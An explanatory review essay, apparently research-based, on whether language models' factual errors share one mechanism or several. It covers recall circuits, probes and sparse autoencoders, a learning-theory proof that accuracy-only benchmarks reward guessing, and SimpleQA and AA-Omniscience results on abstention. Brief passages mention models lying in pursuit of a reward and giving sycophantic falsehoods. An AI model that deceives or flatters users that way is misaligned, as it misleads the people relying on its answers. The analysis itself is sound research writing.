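# Do Language Models' Factual Errors Share One Mechanism or Several?

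## What a factual error is, and what it would mean for errors to share a mechanism

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next, and it can answer a question by adding one token at a time. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude work this way. A factual error is a false answer to a question of fact. Assistants often answer such questions correctly, but their errors tend to be just as fluent as their correct answers, so readers get little warning.

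Much of the literature calls factual errors "hallucinations". Researchers on text generation first used the word for output that didn't match a source document, such as a summary containing a figure that isn't in the document. After large language models appeared, they extended it to false claims about the world, contradictions, bad reasoning and even hedged guesses. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucinations from answers that express doubt, but only four had done so in their own work.

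A model asked where a politician was born, with no document attached, has only its parametric knowledge, which is whatever training has stored in its weights (the billions of numbers that define the network). Misreporting a supplied document is a separate problem, because the right information is in the prompt.

If factual errors share one mechanism, one detector and one remedy might deal with them all, and a single error rate would measure progress. If they come from several, that rate averages over different kinds of failure, and a fix could remove most errors of one kind while leaving another untouched. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* assumes that there are several. Its detector targets wrong answers that are also arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model names the right protein variant on one run and a wrong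 one on the next. The paper distinguishes these errors from misconceptions learned from bad data, lies in pursuit of a reward and systematic failures of reasoning, and calls it "unhelpful" to group such "distinct mechanisms" together. Its assumption that the mechanisms are distinct still needs evidence.

### How a model produces an answer

Take the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which "Apple" correctly completes. The model splits the prompt into tokens and looks up a list of numbers for each. That list is the token's hidden state, and it changes as it passes up through a stack of layers. Every layer adds two things to it. Attention brings in information from the hidden states of earlier tokens, using several units called heads, each of which can draw on different tokens. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each token's state separately. Written out,

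$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $x_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, and $a$ and $m$ are the additions from attention and from the MLP. Since each layer only adds to the state, a researcher can delete one addition, or swap in another, and see what happens to the answer.

After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token ("by") into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software picks the most probable token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, then appends it to the text and runs the model again. Random drawing is one reason the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. Unless the model has a search tool, no step in this loop involves looking up a source or checking the result. The model produces "I don't know" through the same process, so that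 answer appears only if its tokens are selected over alternatives such as "Apple".

### The three-step account of correct recall

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives an account of how the weights turn "Beats Music" into "Apple", and most later work builds on it. In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", the paper calls "Beats Music" the subject, "is owned by" the relation, and the missing word the attribute. The researchers took about 1,200 prompts for each of two models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, using only prompts that the model completed correctly, and disabled parts of the computation to see which ones mattered.

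The early layers enrich the subject by adding related information to the hidden state at the last token of its name. Converted into vocabulary, GPT-2's state for "Iron Man" gives "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Close to half of the top 50 tokens in such states were related to the subject by the study's measure. Cancelling the early MLPs cut that share by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for cancelling attention. Next, information about the relation reaches the final token of the prompt. Attention heads in the upper layers then use the relation to extract one attribute from the enriched subject. Blocking the final token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. The extraction step also selects among attributes, since on average the right one ranked about 1,000th in the subject's own hidden state but first in what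 attention wrote to the final token.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives a shorter version, in which early layers enrich the subject's representation, attention in the middle layers carries the result to the last token, and the upper layers read out the attribute. It omits the earlier step in which information about the relation reaches the last token, and it treats carrying and reading out as separate stages. Both versions are useful but incomplete outlines. Geva and colleagues found extraction by attention in roughly 70% of predictions, even though they looked only at correct answers from two old models. In the other cases, either the models used some other mechanism or the test missed the extraction.

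Studies of newer models have further qualified this account. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the experiments across several model families. They confirmed the role of early MLPs in GPT and Llama models, but in models built on Qwen, early attention contributed more. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that a name has to pass through before the model can give the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the set usually contained several layers with gaps between them, and for most facts a second set, deeper and longer, also sufficed. Because one model can retrieve the same fact through different sets of layers, even correct answers would not share a pathway if "the same pathway" meant the same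 layers. The phrase is only useful for broad stages such as enrichment and extraction.

Models also store more than one answer to many questions. The correct completion of "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" is Real Madrid in 2010 and Juventus in 2020. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, found that the year influences recall along two parallel routes, one through the hidden state of the subject and one directly to the final token. Recall then looks like a choice among stored answers, and a model could in principle store the right answer but output another.

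A process with several stages can fail at any of them. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) sorted errors by whether the true answer ever reached the top 1% of the vocabulary in the MLP outputs at the subject. They attributed an error to extraction if it did and to enrichment if it didn't. Extraction accounted for 78% of errors in Llama-2 and 33% in GPT-J, though a different cutoff would move errors from one group to the other. In both groups, attention in the upper layers also failed to single out the true answer, so the groups differ in whether an earlier step had already gone wrong.

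### Probes, AUROC, sparse autoencoders and steering

Most of the evidence about models' internals comes from a few tools. One is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states. They run the model on many questions, save the hidden state at some layer, mark each answer right or wrong, and fit a weighted sum of the numbers in the state to predict the mark. If the probe succeeds on new questions, the state contains information about whether the answer is right, but this doesn't show that the model uses that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), points out that the information may be left over from earlier processing, and that the probe may have found something that only correlates with the property of interest. For example, a probe trained to detect errors could be detecting obscure names instead, if the model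 errs more often on questions about them.

AUROC is the usual measure of how well such detectors perform. It is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen error a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.0, while a value well below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score correct answers higher than errors. AUROC does not require a cut-off, which makes detectors easy to compare, but it therefore does not measure how many false alarms a detector would raise at a cut-off used in practice.

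Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network meant to address this. It approximates a hidden state $h$ as $Dz$, a sum of features from a large dictionary $D$, weighted by $z$. Only a few features are active at a time, so most entries of $z$ are zero. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, and can then turn it up or down. Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features may be illusory or have no causal role.

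Steering changes a hidden state while the model runs. The researcher adds a vector to it,

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

with $\alpha$ setting the strength. A common choice for $v$ is the average state when the model does one thing minus the average state when it does another, say refusing a request and complying with it. If the behaviour then shifts as predicted, the direction has some causal influence on it, which a probe alone can't establish. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) calls steering a fragile tool, because its effects depend on the layer, the strength, the prompts and the model, and a vector that improves one behaviour may damage another.

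### Four things "mechanism" can mean

Barez and colleagues use "mechanism" to mean the organisation of a model's activations, the units that represent things in them, and the transformations that together produce a behaviour. People who argue about the causes of factual errors use the word even more broadly, in at least four senses.

"Mechanism" can mean a cause in training. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that the quality of factual recall, measured on scholarly references, rises along an S-shaped curve with model size and with how often a topic appears in the training data. The fit explains about 60% of the variation across 16 models. A curve like this can predict which facts a model will tend to get wrong, but it doesn't show what happens inside the model on a given question. A rare fact might be missing altogether, or present too weakly for the model to recall it.

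"Mechanism" can also mean a pathway of computation, such as the steps by which a model enriches its representation of a subject and then extracts an attribute from it. It can also mean a component, such as a neuron or feature, whose activity produces errors, or a policy, meaning the model's general tendency to answer or abstain when its information is poor.

Two errors can share a mechanism in one of these senses and differ in another. Cheang and colleagues give two examples. A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is drawing on a real association, the same one that gives the correct completion of "Barack Obama studied in the city of". A model that completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland" may have stored nothing about Brenda Johnston. The two errors are alike in policy, since in both the model names a city when it should have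 abstained or done better. They differ in pathway, because only the Obama error depends on what the model has learned about the subject. Cheang and colleagues call the Obama error associated and the Johnston error unassociated. In pathway, the Obama error has more in common with a correct answer than with the Johnston error.

Whether two errors share a training cause depends on how the cause is described. Both may come from training that rewards giving an answer, while it may also be true that one comes from too little text about a person and the other from a great deal of text linking a person to the wrong city. Comparing pathways also doesn't show whether the errors share components, because a single neuron could be active in both cases while most of the surrounding computation differs. So a finding that errors share a training cause needn't contradict a finding that they have separate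 pathways, even if the first is reported as one mechanism and the second as two.

### Four candidate explanations

The proposed explanations mix these senses. In the first, misjudged recognition, a model has an internal signal for names it can recall facts about, and it answers wrongly when the signal is on but the particular fact is missing. In the second, failed recall, the fact is encoded, meaning that the model can reproduce it in at least one favourable context (such as the passage it probably learned it from), but the question fails to bring it out. In the third, pressure to complete the text fluently, training on next tokens favours some plausible continuation, so a city follows "born in the city of" whether or not the weights contain the right one. In the fourth, miscalibrated abstention, the model says "I don't know" too rarely given how often it is wrong, perhaps because its training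 scored a guess higher than no answer.

These explanations overlap. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* combines two of them by linking errors to training that rewards fluent answers over calibrated abstention, where calibration means the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A single error may also need two explanations, for instance if the model fails to recall a fact and a pressure towards fluency leads it to fill the gap. Showing that one explanation holds for some errors therefore does little to rule out the others.

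### Three tests

One test of a shared mechanism is whether a detector trained on some errors finds others. In *HACK* (2025), the performance of probes trained on errors from one style of prompt fell by less than 5% when they were applied to another, which suggests that the errors have something in common internally. The common factor could be incidental, such as the obscurity of the subjects, so the comparison has to control for such factors. Failure to transfer is also ambiguous. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on sycophantic falsehoods, which tell users what they want to hear, failed on ordinary false statements, but a probe trained on all the types of falsehood together did well on each. The sycophancy probes had evidently learned cues specific to sycophancy and missed a signal that the types share.

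Another test is whether one intervention affects all errors. This is more demanding, because neurons that predict errors may have no effect on them. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) describes neurons whose activity predicts errors, yet switching them off changed the error rate by only about 0.2 percentage points, which is within the range expected by chance. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) did find effects larger than those of random neurons, but still argues that researchers should judge detection and localisation separately. Null results can also mislead, because removing a component that normally matters may change nothing if the model has backup routes, as Hochman and colleagues found for recall. An intervention that reduces errors is informative only if it preserves correct answers, since making the model reply "I don't know" to everything would eliminate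 every confident error, whatever produced it.

The remaining test, and the one closest to practical use, is whether different errors need different fixes. Kim and colleagues predict that simple changes to the prompt or to how the software picks tokens should correct semantic illusions, their name for errors that some rewording corrects. Correcting confabulations, by which they mean confident errors that no rewording corrects, should require new knowledge. This prediction is partly circular, since an error classed as a semantic illusion because rewording corrected it will naturally respond to rewording. Testing the prediction provides evidence about mechanisms only when the fix being tested differs from the procedure that sorted the errors.

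## Theory and released models: do training incentives explain the errors?

The best case for a common cause comes from learning theory, the mathematics of what a system can infer from examples, and it places that cause in training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, sets out the argument. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, revises it and adds experiments on released models.

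They attribute errors to both pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, a network learns to predict a huge body of text, and the researchers prove that this leads to some false statements even if every sentence in the text is true. In post-training, developers turn the predictor into an assistant and could teach it to abstain. But they compare models on benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than an otherwise identical one that abstains. The preprint opens with a typical example. When asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

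### From judging statements to generating them

A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that only recites sentences from an error-free corpus. But both fit the distribution of text badly, and pretraining optimizes for a good fit. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model with a good fit must generate errors whenever its own probabilities are a poor guide to which statements are true.

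The proof starts with a finite set of plausible statements, some valid ($\mathcal{V}$) and some false ($\mathcal{E}$, for errors). The training corpus is a sample from a distribution $p$ that contains only valid statements. The model has learned an approximation to it, $\hat{p}$, and its error rate is the probability that it generates a member of $\mathcal{E}$:

$$\mathrm{err} = \hat{p}(\mathcal{E})$$

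The next step is to use the generator as a judge. In a test called Is-It-Valid, half of the items are valid statements sampled from $p$, and the other half are errors, each equally likely. The judge accepts a statement as valid if the model's probability of generating it is above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of errors. (A model that generated only errors, all equally often, would give each one that probability.) The share of items the judge gets wrong is $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$.

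The judge can go wrong by accepting an error. Each error makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, but the judge accepts it only if the model generates it with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, which is twice that share. So each accepted error adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the judge's.

The judge can also reject a valid statement because the model gives it too little probability. Suppose such statements make up 30% of the training distribution, and therefore 15% of the test. A model that fits its data will also put about 30% of its own output below the threshold. Valid statements can't fill that 30%. There are only $|\mathcal{V}|$ of them, each with a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so together they fill at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$. Errors have to fill the rest, which again comes to about twice the judge's 15%. Adding the two cases gives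 the bound:

$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the gap between the share of the training distribution above the threshold and the share of the model's output above it.

The bound can be very tight, as the example of a single birthday shows. Suppose a model has to state a birthday that its corpus never gave, and spreads its probability evenly over 365 days. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and each date's probability of 1/365 is just below it. The judge rejects every date, which is right for all the errors and wrong for the one valid date, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is 1/2. With $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ at 1/364 and $\delta$ at zero, the bound is 363/364. The model's true error rate is 364/365, and both round to 99.7%.

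The bound is informative only when $\delta$ is small. Pretraining should keep it small, because if the model put too much or too little of its output probability above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, so training would push it to do so. Kalai and colleagues call this a weak form of calibration. It differs from the match between confidence and correctness that users care about. A model that declined exactly the questions it would get wrong would have excellent judgement about its own answers but a large $\delta$, because people decline to answer much less often in the text it learned from. The researchers therefore argue that errors are unavoidable only for pretrained models. As evidence that post-training can disrupt calibration, they reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning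 (training by reward) and less so afterwards.

With prompts, the bound's middle ratio becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. A true-or-false question has only one wrong answer, which makes the ratio at least 1 and the bound useless, so the paper proves a separate result for multiple choice.

### What facts seen once predict

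Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to tell correct spellings from incorrect ones and rarely misspells words. Birthdays and other arbitrary facts follow no pattern, and Kalai and colleagues model them by assuming that the right answer to each question is random and independent of every other answer. Under this assumption, even a very capable model cannot infer a fact that its training corpus left out.

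Nobody can list all the facts a corpus omits, but the number that it states only once gives an estimate. The singleton rate is

$$\mathrm{sr} = \frac{|\mathcal{S}|}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of questions whose answer appears in exactly one of them. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the animals in a naturalist's catch are the only ones of their species, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is about a fifth. In the same way, if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the corpus, about 20% of new birthday questions should concern people whose birthdays never appeared, and a calibrated pretrained model should get at least that share wrong.

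The full theorem subtracts some corrections. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; \mathrm{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{K} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $K$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. Take 100 million training examples, 20 million of them one-off birthdays, and a perfectly calibrated model. The term with $K$ is 2/364, or 0.5 percentage points, and the last term is 1.5 points, so the floor is about 18%. With only a million examples and the same singleton rate, the last term grows to almost 12 points and the floor drops below 8%. The researchers also prove that some efficient, calibrated algorithm would make errors on no more than about 20.1% of questions in the larger case, so the singleton rate is close to the best achievable.

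The errors in this bound come from facts the model never saw, so the bound would hold even if the model memorised every fact it saw once. The theorem is thus mostly about missing information. It makes no prediction about recall failures, where the model has encoded a fact but the question doesn't elicit it. Because the theorem sets only a lower limit on errors, it is compatible with any number of recall failures.

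Beyond birthdays, the evidence is mixed. Country capitals appear often in training text, and models rarely get them wrong, as expected. Kalai and colleagues also cite an empirical study by Miao and Kearns that largely supports the link between errors, singleton rates and calibration. Scholarly references fit less well. Authors, publishers and libraries repeat a publication's title in many places, so the singleton rate for titles should be low, yet invented references are among the best-known errors that language models make. This doesn't contradict the theory, because a minimum error rate of zero still allows errors, but the theory's most quoted result doesn't explain them. Kalai and colleagues suggest another cause, which is that a neural network stores titles less well than a database would.

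### One theory with several sources of error

That second cause belongs to a class that Kalai and colleagues call poor models. A model may be unable to represent the right rule, or it may be able to represent the rule but fit it badly. Their simplest case is a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. After "completely out of", it can't use the start of the sentence, so if "She lost it" and "He lost it" are equally common openings, it will choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time. Letter counting is a more recent case. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. It receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", not letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which generates a long chain of reasoning first, spells the word out and counts correctly.

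The preprint lists three more sources of error. Some questions, such as a request to decrypt a message, are too hard to compute. Some differ too much from the training text, such as whether a pound of feathers weighs more than a pound of lead. And some errors come directly from false statements in the training text. The proof assumes there are no such statements, but real corpora contain many.

The researchers call all of these "errors in binary classification", and the theory unifies them in that sense. This is a weak kind of unity, because every wrong answer in an exam is a failure to tell a right answer from a wrong one, whether the student never met the material, misremembered it or learned it from a bad textbook. The sources of error in the preprint also call for different remedies. Spelling a word out fixes letter counting, but reasoning can't produce a birthday that the corpus never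 mentioned, and removing false statements from the corpus would help with neither.

The theory also doesn't specify the computation inside the model. Kalai and colleagues stress that their analysis doesn't depend on the Transformer architecture or on predicting one word at a time, and they reject the view that errors come from autocompletion as such. They attribute errors to fitting a distribution of text, by any method. Only the output probabilities $\hat{p}$ enter the proof, so two networks with identical output probabilities have identical error rates, even if one fails when it enriches the subject and the other when it extracts the attribute. "Obama was born in Chicago" and "Brenda Johnston was born in Portland" are both just members of $\mathcal{E}$. The theorem therefore can't be used to determine how many pathways lead to error, and finding ten separate ones wouldn't contradict it.

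### Why guessing pays

The second part of the argument is about what a model gains by answering. Suppose a benchmark gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for an error, with $t$ between 0 and 1. A model whose answer has a probability $c$ of being right can expect a score of

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better than abstaining only if its expected score is positive. Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $c(1-t) > (1-c)t$, and cancelling $ct$ leaves $c > t$. The penalty therefore sets the confidence above which a model should answer. Here is how the rule applies to an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

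| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | abstain |

Most benchmarks use the scoring in the first row. A randomly guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining, which always scores zero. A model trained to maximise accuracy should therefore never abstain. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave essentially no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an unhelpful "I don't know" could still score 3 or 4, while an answer with factual errors could score 5 or 6.

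Penalizing errors is an old idea that some school exams have used. The researchers add that the question should state the penalty, which they call an open rubric. For example, a question might end with a note that errors lose 3 points, or equivalently that abstaining earns 75% of the credit. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often abstains and one that often guesses will each win on some benchmarks, and no model can be best on all of them unless it is always right. A model that can see the penalty can guess freely when there is none and abstain more often when there is one.

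They tried this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with four leading models from the second half of 2025. They also tested a simple fix in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The table shows the results without a stated rubric. The error rate is the accuracy minus the score at penalty 1, and the remaining responses are abstentions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
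|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed far more wrong answers than right ones, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt included the rubric, the check improved scores at every penalty. The zero-penalty result is a little less impressive because the researchers changed the procedure for that case so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained.

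About a third of the errors remained after the check for three of the models, and two thirds remained for Claude Opus 4.5, which already declined about a third of the questions. Some of these errors will have remained because the model happened to repeat a wrong guess or made a mistake when comparing its own answers. Others are presumably wrong answers that the model gives every time. An incentive to guess when unsure is a natural explanation for answers that change from run to run, but it explains much less about stable errors, because the model may show no sign of being unsure.

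Open rubrics also show badly calibrated abstention directly. All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. Without the check, every model finished with a negative score at penalties of 3 and 9, and would have done better by declining every question.

### Objections

Several writers have argued that hallucination is inevitable in language models, one group on the grounds that no computer can solve every problem. Kalai and colleagues answer with the counterexample of a program that has a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This refutes strict inevitability, but few people would want to use such a program. The preprint cites work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, and by Kalavasis and colleagues, on a trade-off between avoiding invalid output and covering the full range of valid output. The counterexample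 doesn't settle the practical question of how many correct answers a useful assistant must give up to avoid an error.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for a general audience, disputes the view that hallucinations will fade as models get more accurate. It argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions have no available answer. It adds that a small model can recognize its limits more easily than a large one. A model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that has learned a little must estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

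A practical objection to open rubrics is that people rarely state a penalty when they ask a chatbot a question. Kalai and colleagues concede this and accept that hidden scoring has the advantage of resembling ordinary use. A model that does well when the prompt names a threshold might still misjudge the stakes when nobody mentions them, for instance in a question about the load limit of a lift.

The proof shows that accuracy scores reward guessing, and the audit shows that such scores are common, but neither shows how much of any released model's guessing comes from them. According to OpenAI's summary, evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations but motivate developers to build models that guess. Developers can evidently resist that motive, since OpenAI released a model that declines to answer half of SimpleQA's questions while the leaderboards still favoured accuracy.

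### Two models with similar accuracy and very different error rates

That model is GPT-5-mini. OpenAI compared it, with thinking switched on, to the older o4-mini. Kalai and colleagues later repeated the test and got somewhat different results. They also ran the test with an open rubric, setting the penalty at zero and asking for a best guess.

| Model and test | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
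| GPT-5-mini, OpenAI | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini, OpenAI | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-mini, repeat | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, repeat | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, asked to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, asked to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

o4-mini is a few points more accurate in both ordinary comparisons, although it makes about three times as many errors. When the prompt requires a guess, the two models score nearly the same on every measure. So nearly all of the difference in their error rates came from how readily they answered rather than how many facts they could produce.

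The last rows also show that GPT-5-mini was separating the questions it could answer from those it couldn't, though imperfectly. In the ordinary test, it was right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer. When the prompt pushed it to answer nearly all the rest, its correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its errors by 55.9. If its accuracy on the first group stayed about the same, it was right on only about 9% of the questions it had previously declined.

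This test is the strongest behavioural evidence for a shared policy behind many errors, because it holds the weights fixed. One sentence in the prompt raised the same model's error rate from 21% to 77%. Abstaining stopped GPT-5-mini from stating falsehoods on the questions it declined, but did not supply the missing facts. Incentives can explain why a model gives a false answer when it can't recall a fact, but they don't explain why it can't recall the fact, or whether the fact is absent from the weights or merely inaccessible.

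### Do more accurate models abstain better?

SimpleQA has only a few current models to compare here, but *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a newer benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, covers many. It measures recall and abstention together. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the scoring rule above with $t$ at 0.5. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero when the benchmark launched, and the best scored 13.

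Scores have since risen considerably. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision, dropped questions that most models had come to answer correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads on it with 54, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has 48 and its Claude Fable 5.1 has 46. Fable 5.1 leads on accuracy alone, with 68%.

The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, defined as the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and abstentions. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. This rate is not the share of questions a model gets wrong. A model with 60 right answers, 10 wrong and 30 abstentions has a rate of 25%. If it answered 20 of those 30 questions correctly instead of abstaining, its rate would double to 50% with no more wrong answers.

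Calculating how often each model is right and wrong from the published figures gives a fairer comparison. Fable 5.1 is right on 68% of questions and has a net score of 46, which implies that it is wrong on about 22%. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which imply that it is right on about 59% and wrong on slightly under 5%. So when Carbon gives a definite answer, it is right about 93% of the time, compared with 76% for Fable 5.1. Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 leads by 68 to 59. With a penalty of 1, Carbon leads by 54 to 46, and with a penalty of 3, it would lead by about 45 to 2.

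High accuracy doesn't guarantee good abstention. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a report on the launch of Claude Fable 5, that model ranked first on accuracy and 15th on avoiding hallucination. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its successor, Fable 5.1, raised accuracy from 65.4% to 67.2%, while its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. As shares of all questions, right and wrong answers each rose by about 1.8 points, so the net score stayed level. Anthropic reports that on questions answered without sources, Claude Mythos 5.1 also abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8, and it too answered more often when uncertain.

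OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was more cautious than Fable 5.1. It led the first version of the benchmark with 44 to Fable 5.1's 43, according to an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis. It wasn't among the three most accurate entries, so its lead must have come from making fewer errors. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest hallucination rate in that ranking, at 1%. This means that when it failed to give a correct answer, it almost never gave a wrong one. The rate doesn't measure how many facts the model can recall.

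Abstention can also improve while accuracy barely changes. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. In a later ranking by Artificial Analysis, its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an accuracy of 55%, compared with 56% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* put the newer model's hallucination rate 38 points lower. These figures imply that the share of questions answered wrongly fell from roughly 40% to about 22%.

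Developers therefore seem able to change knowledge and abstention separately. Accuracy tends to rise with model size, at least among models with public weights, where Artificial Analysis (2026) reports a strong relationship. Abstention seems to depend more on post-training, but the figures for released models don't prove this, because companies seldom disclose what they changed between versions. The incentives are also changing. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now gives accuracy on this benchmark 10% of the weight in the company's main index and a low hallucination rate another 5%. If Kalai and colleagues are right about what drives developers, models released under the new weighting should abstain more than their predecessors.

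Comparisons like these show very little about what happens inside a model. A wrong answer from Fable 5.1 counts the same whether the model never stored the fact, stored it but couldn't retrieve it, or had a stronger association that overrode it. A score may also combine answers from more than one model. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, a safety mechanism passed about 8% of the tasks in the wider index to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8.

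Gemini 3.1 Pro's large improvement in abstention has more than one possible explanation. Its errors fell by roughly 17 points, while its accuracy fell by only about a point. If Google had only made the model less likely to answer, it should have lost some correct answers along with the wrong ones, as GPT-5-mini did. That change alone could explain the small drop in accuracy if nearly all the answers Gemini stopped giving were wrong. But the model may also have become better at detecting its wrong answers, or new knowledge may have made up for most of the correct answers it lost by abstaining more. Totals of right, wrong and missing answers can't separate these possibilities, which is a reason to look for the internal features that govern whether a model answers at all.

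## Experiments on recognising an entity and declining to answer

To abstain on the right questions, a model needs an internal signal that separates the facts it can recall from those it can't. When a question is about a named person, place or work, familiarity with the name could serve as a rough signal, and the misjudged-recognition explanation assumes that models rely on it. Researchers have found features that respond to familiar names in several models. It is less clear how much those models' decisions to answer depend on these features, and work from autumn 2026 gives reasons for doubt.

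### Features for known and unknown entities in Gemma

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such features in Gemma 2, a family of small open-weight models from Google. They took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had the model complete statements about them, such as who directed *12 Angry Men*. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest. They admit the labels are rough, since a model can guess a fact correctly or fail to recall one about an entity it has learned a lot about.

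They then used SAEs to break down the hidden state at the last token of each name, and scored every feature by

$$s^{\text{known}} = f^{\text{known}} - f^{\text{unknown}}$$

where $f$ is the share of entities in each group that activate the feature. A feature active on 80% of known entities and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.7. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for detecting unknown entities. A high score on basketball players alone might only reflect something about athletes, so the researchers ranked features by their worst score across the four types. They also dropped any feature that was active on more than 2% of ordinary tokens. The best features were in the middle layers.

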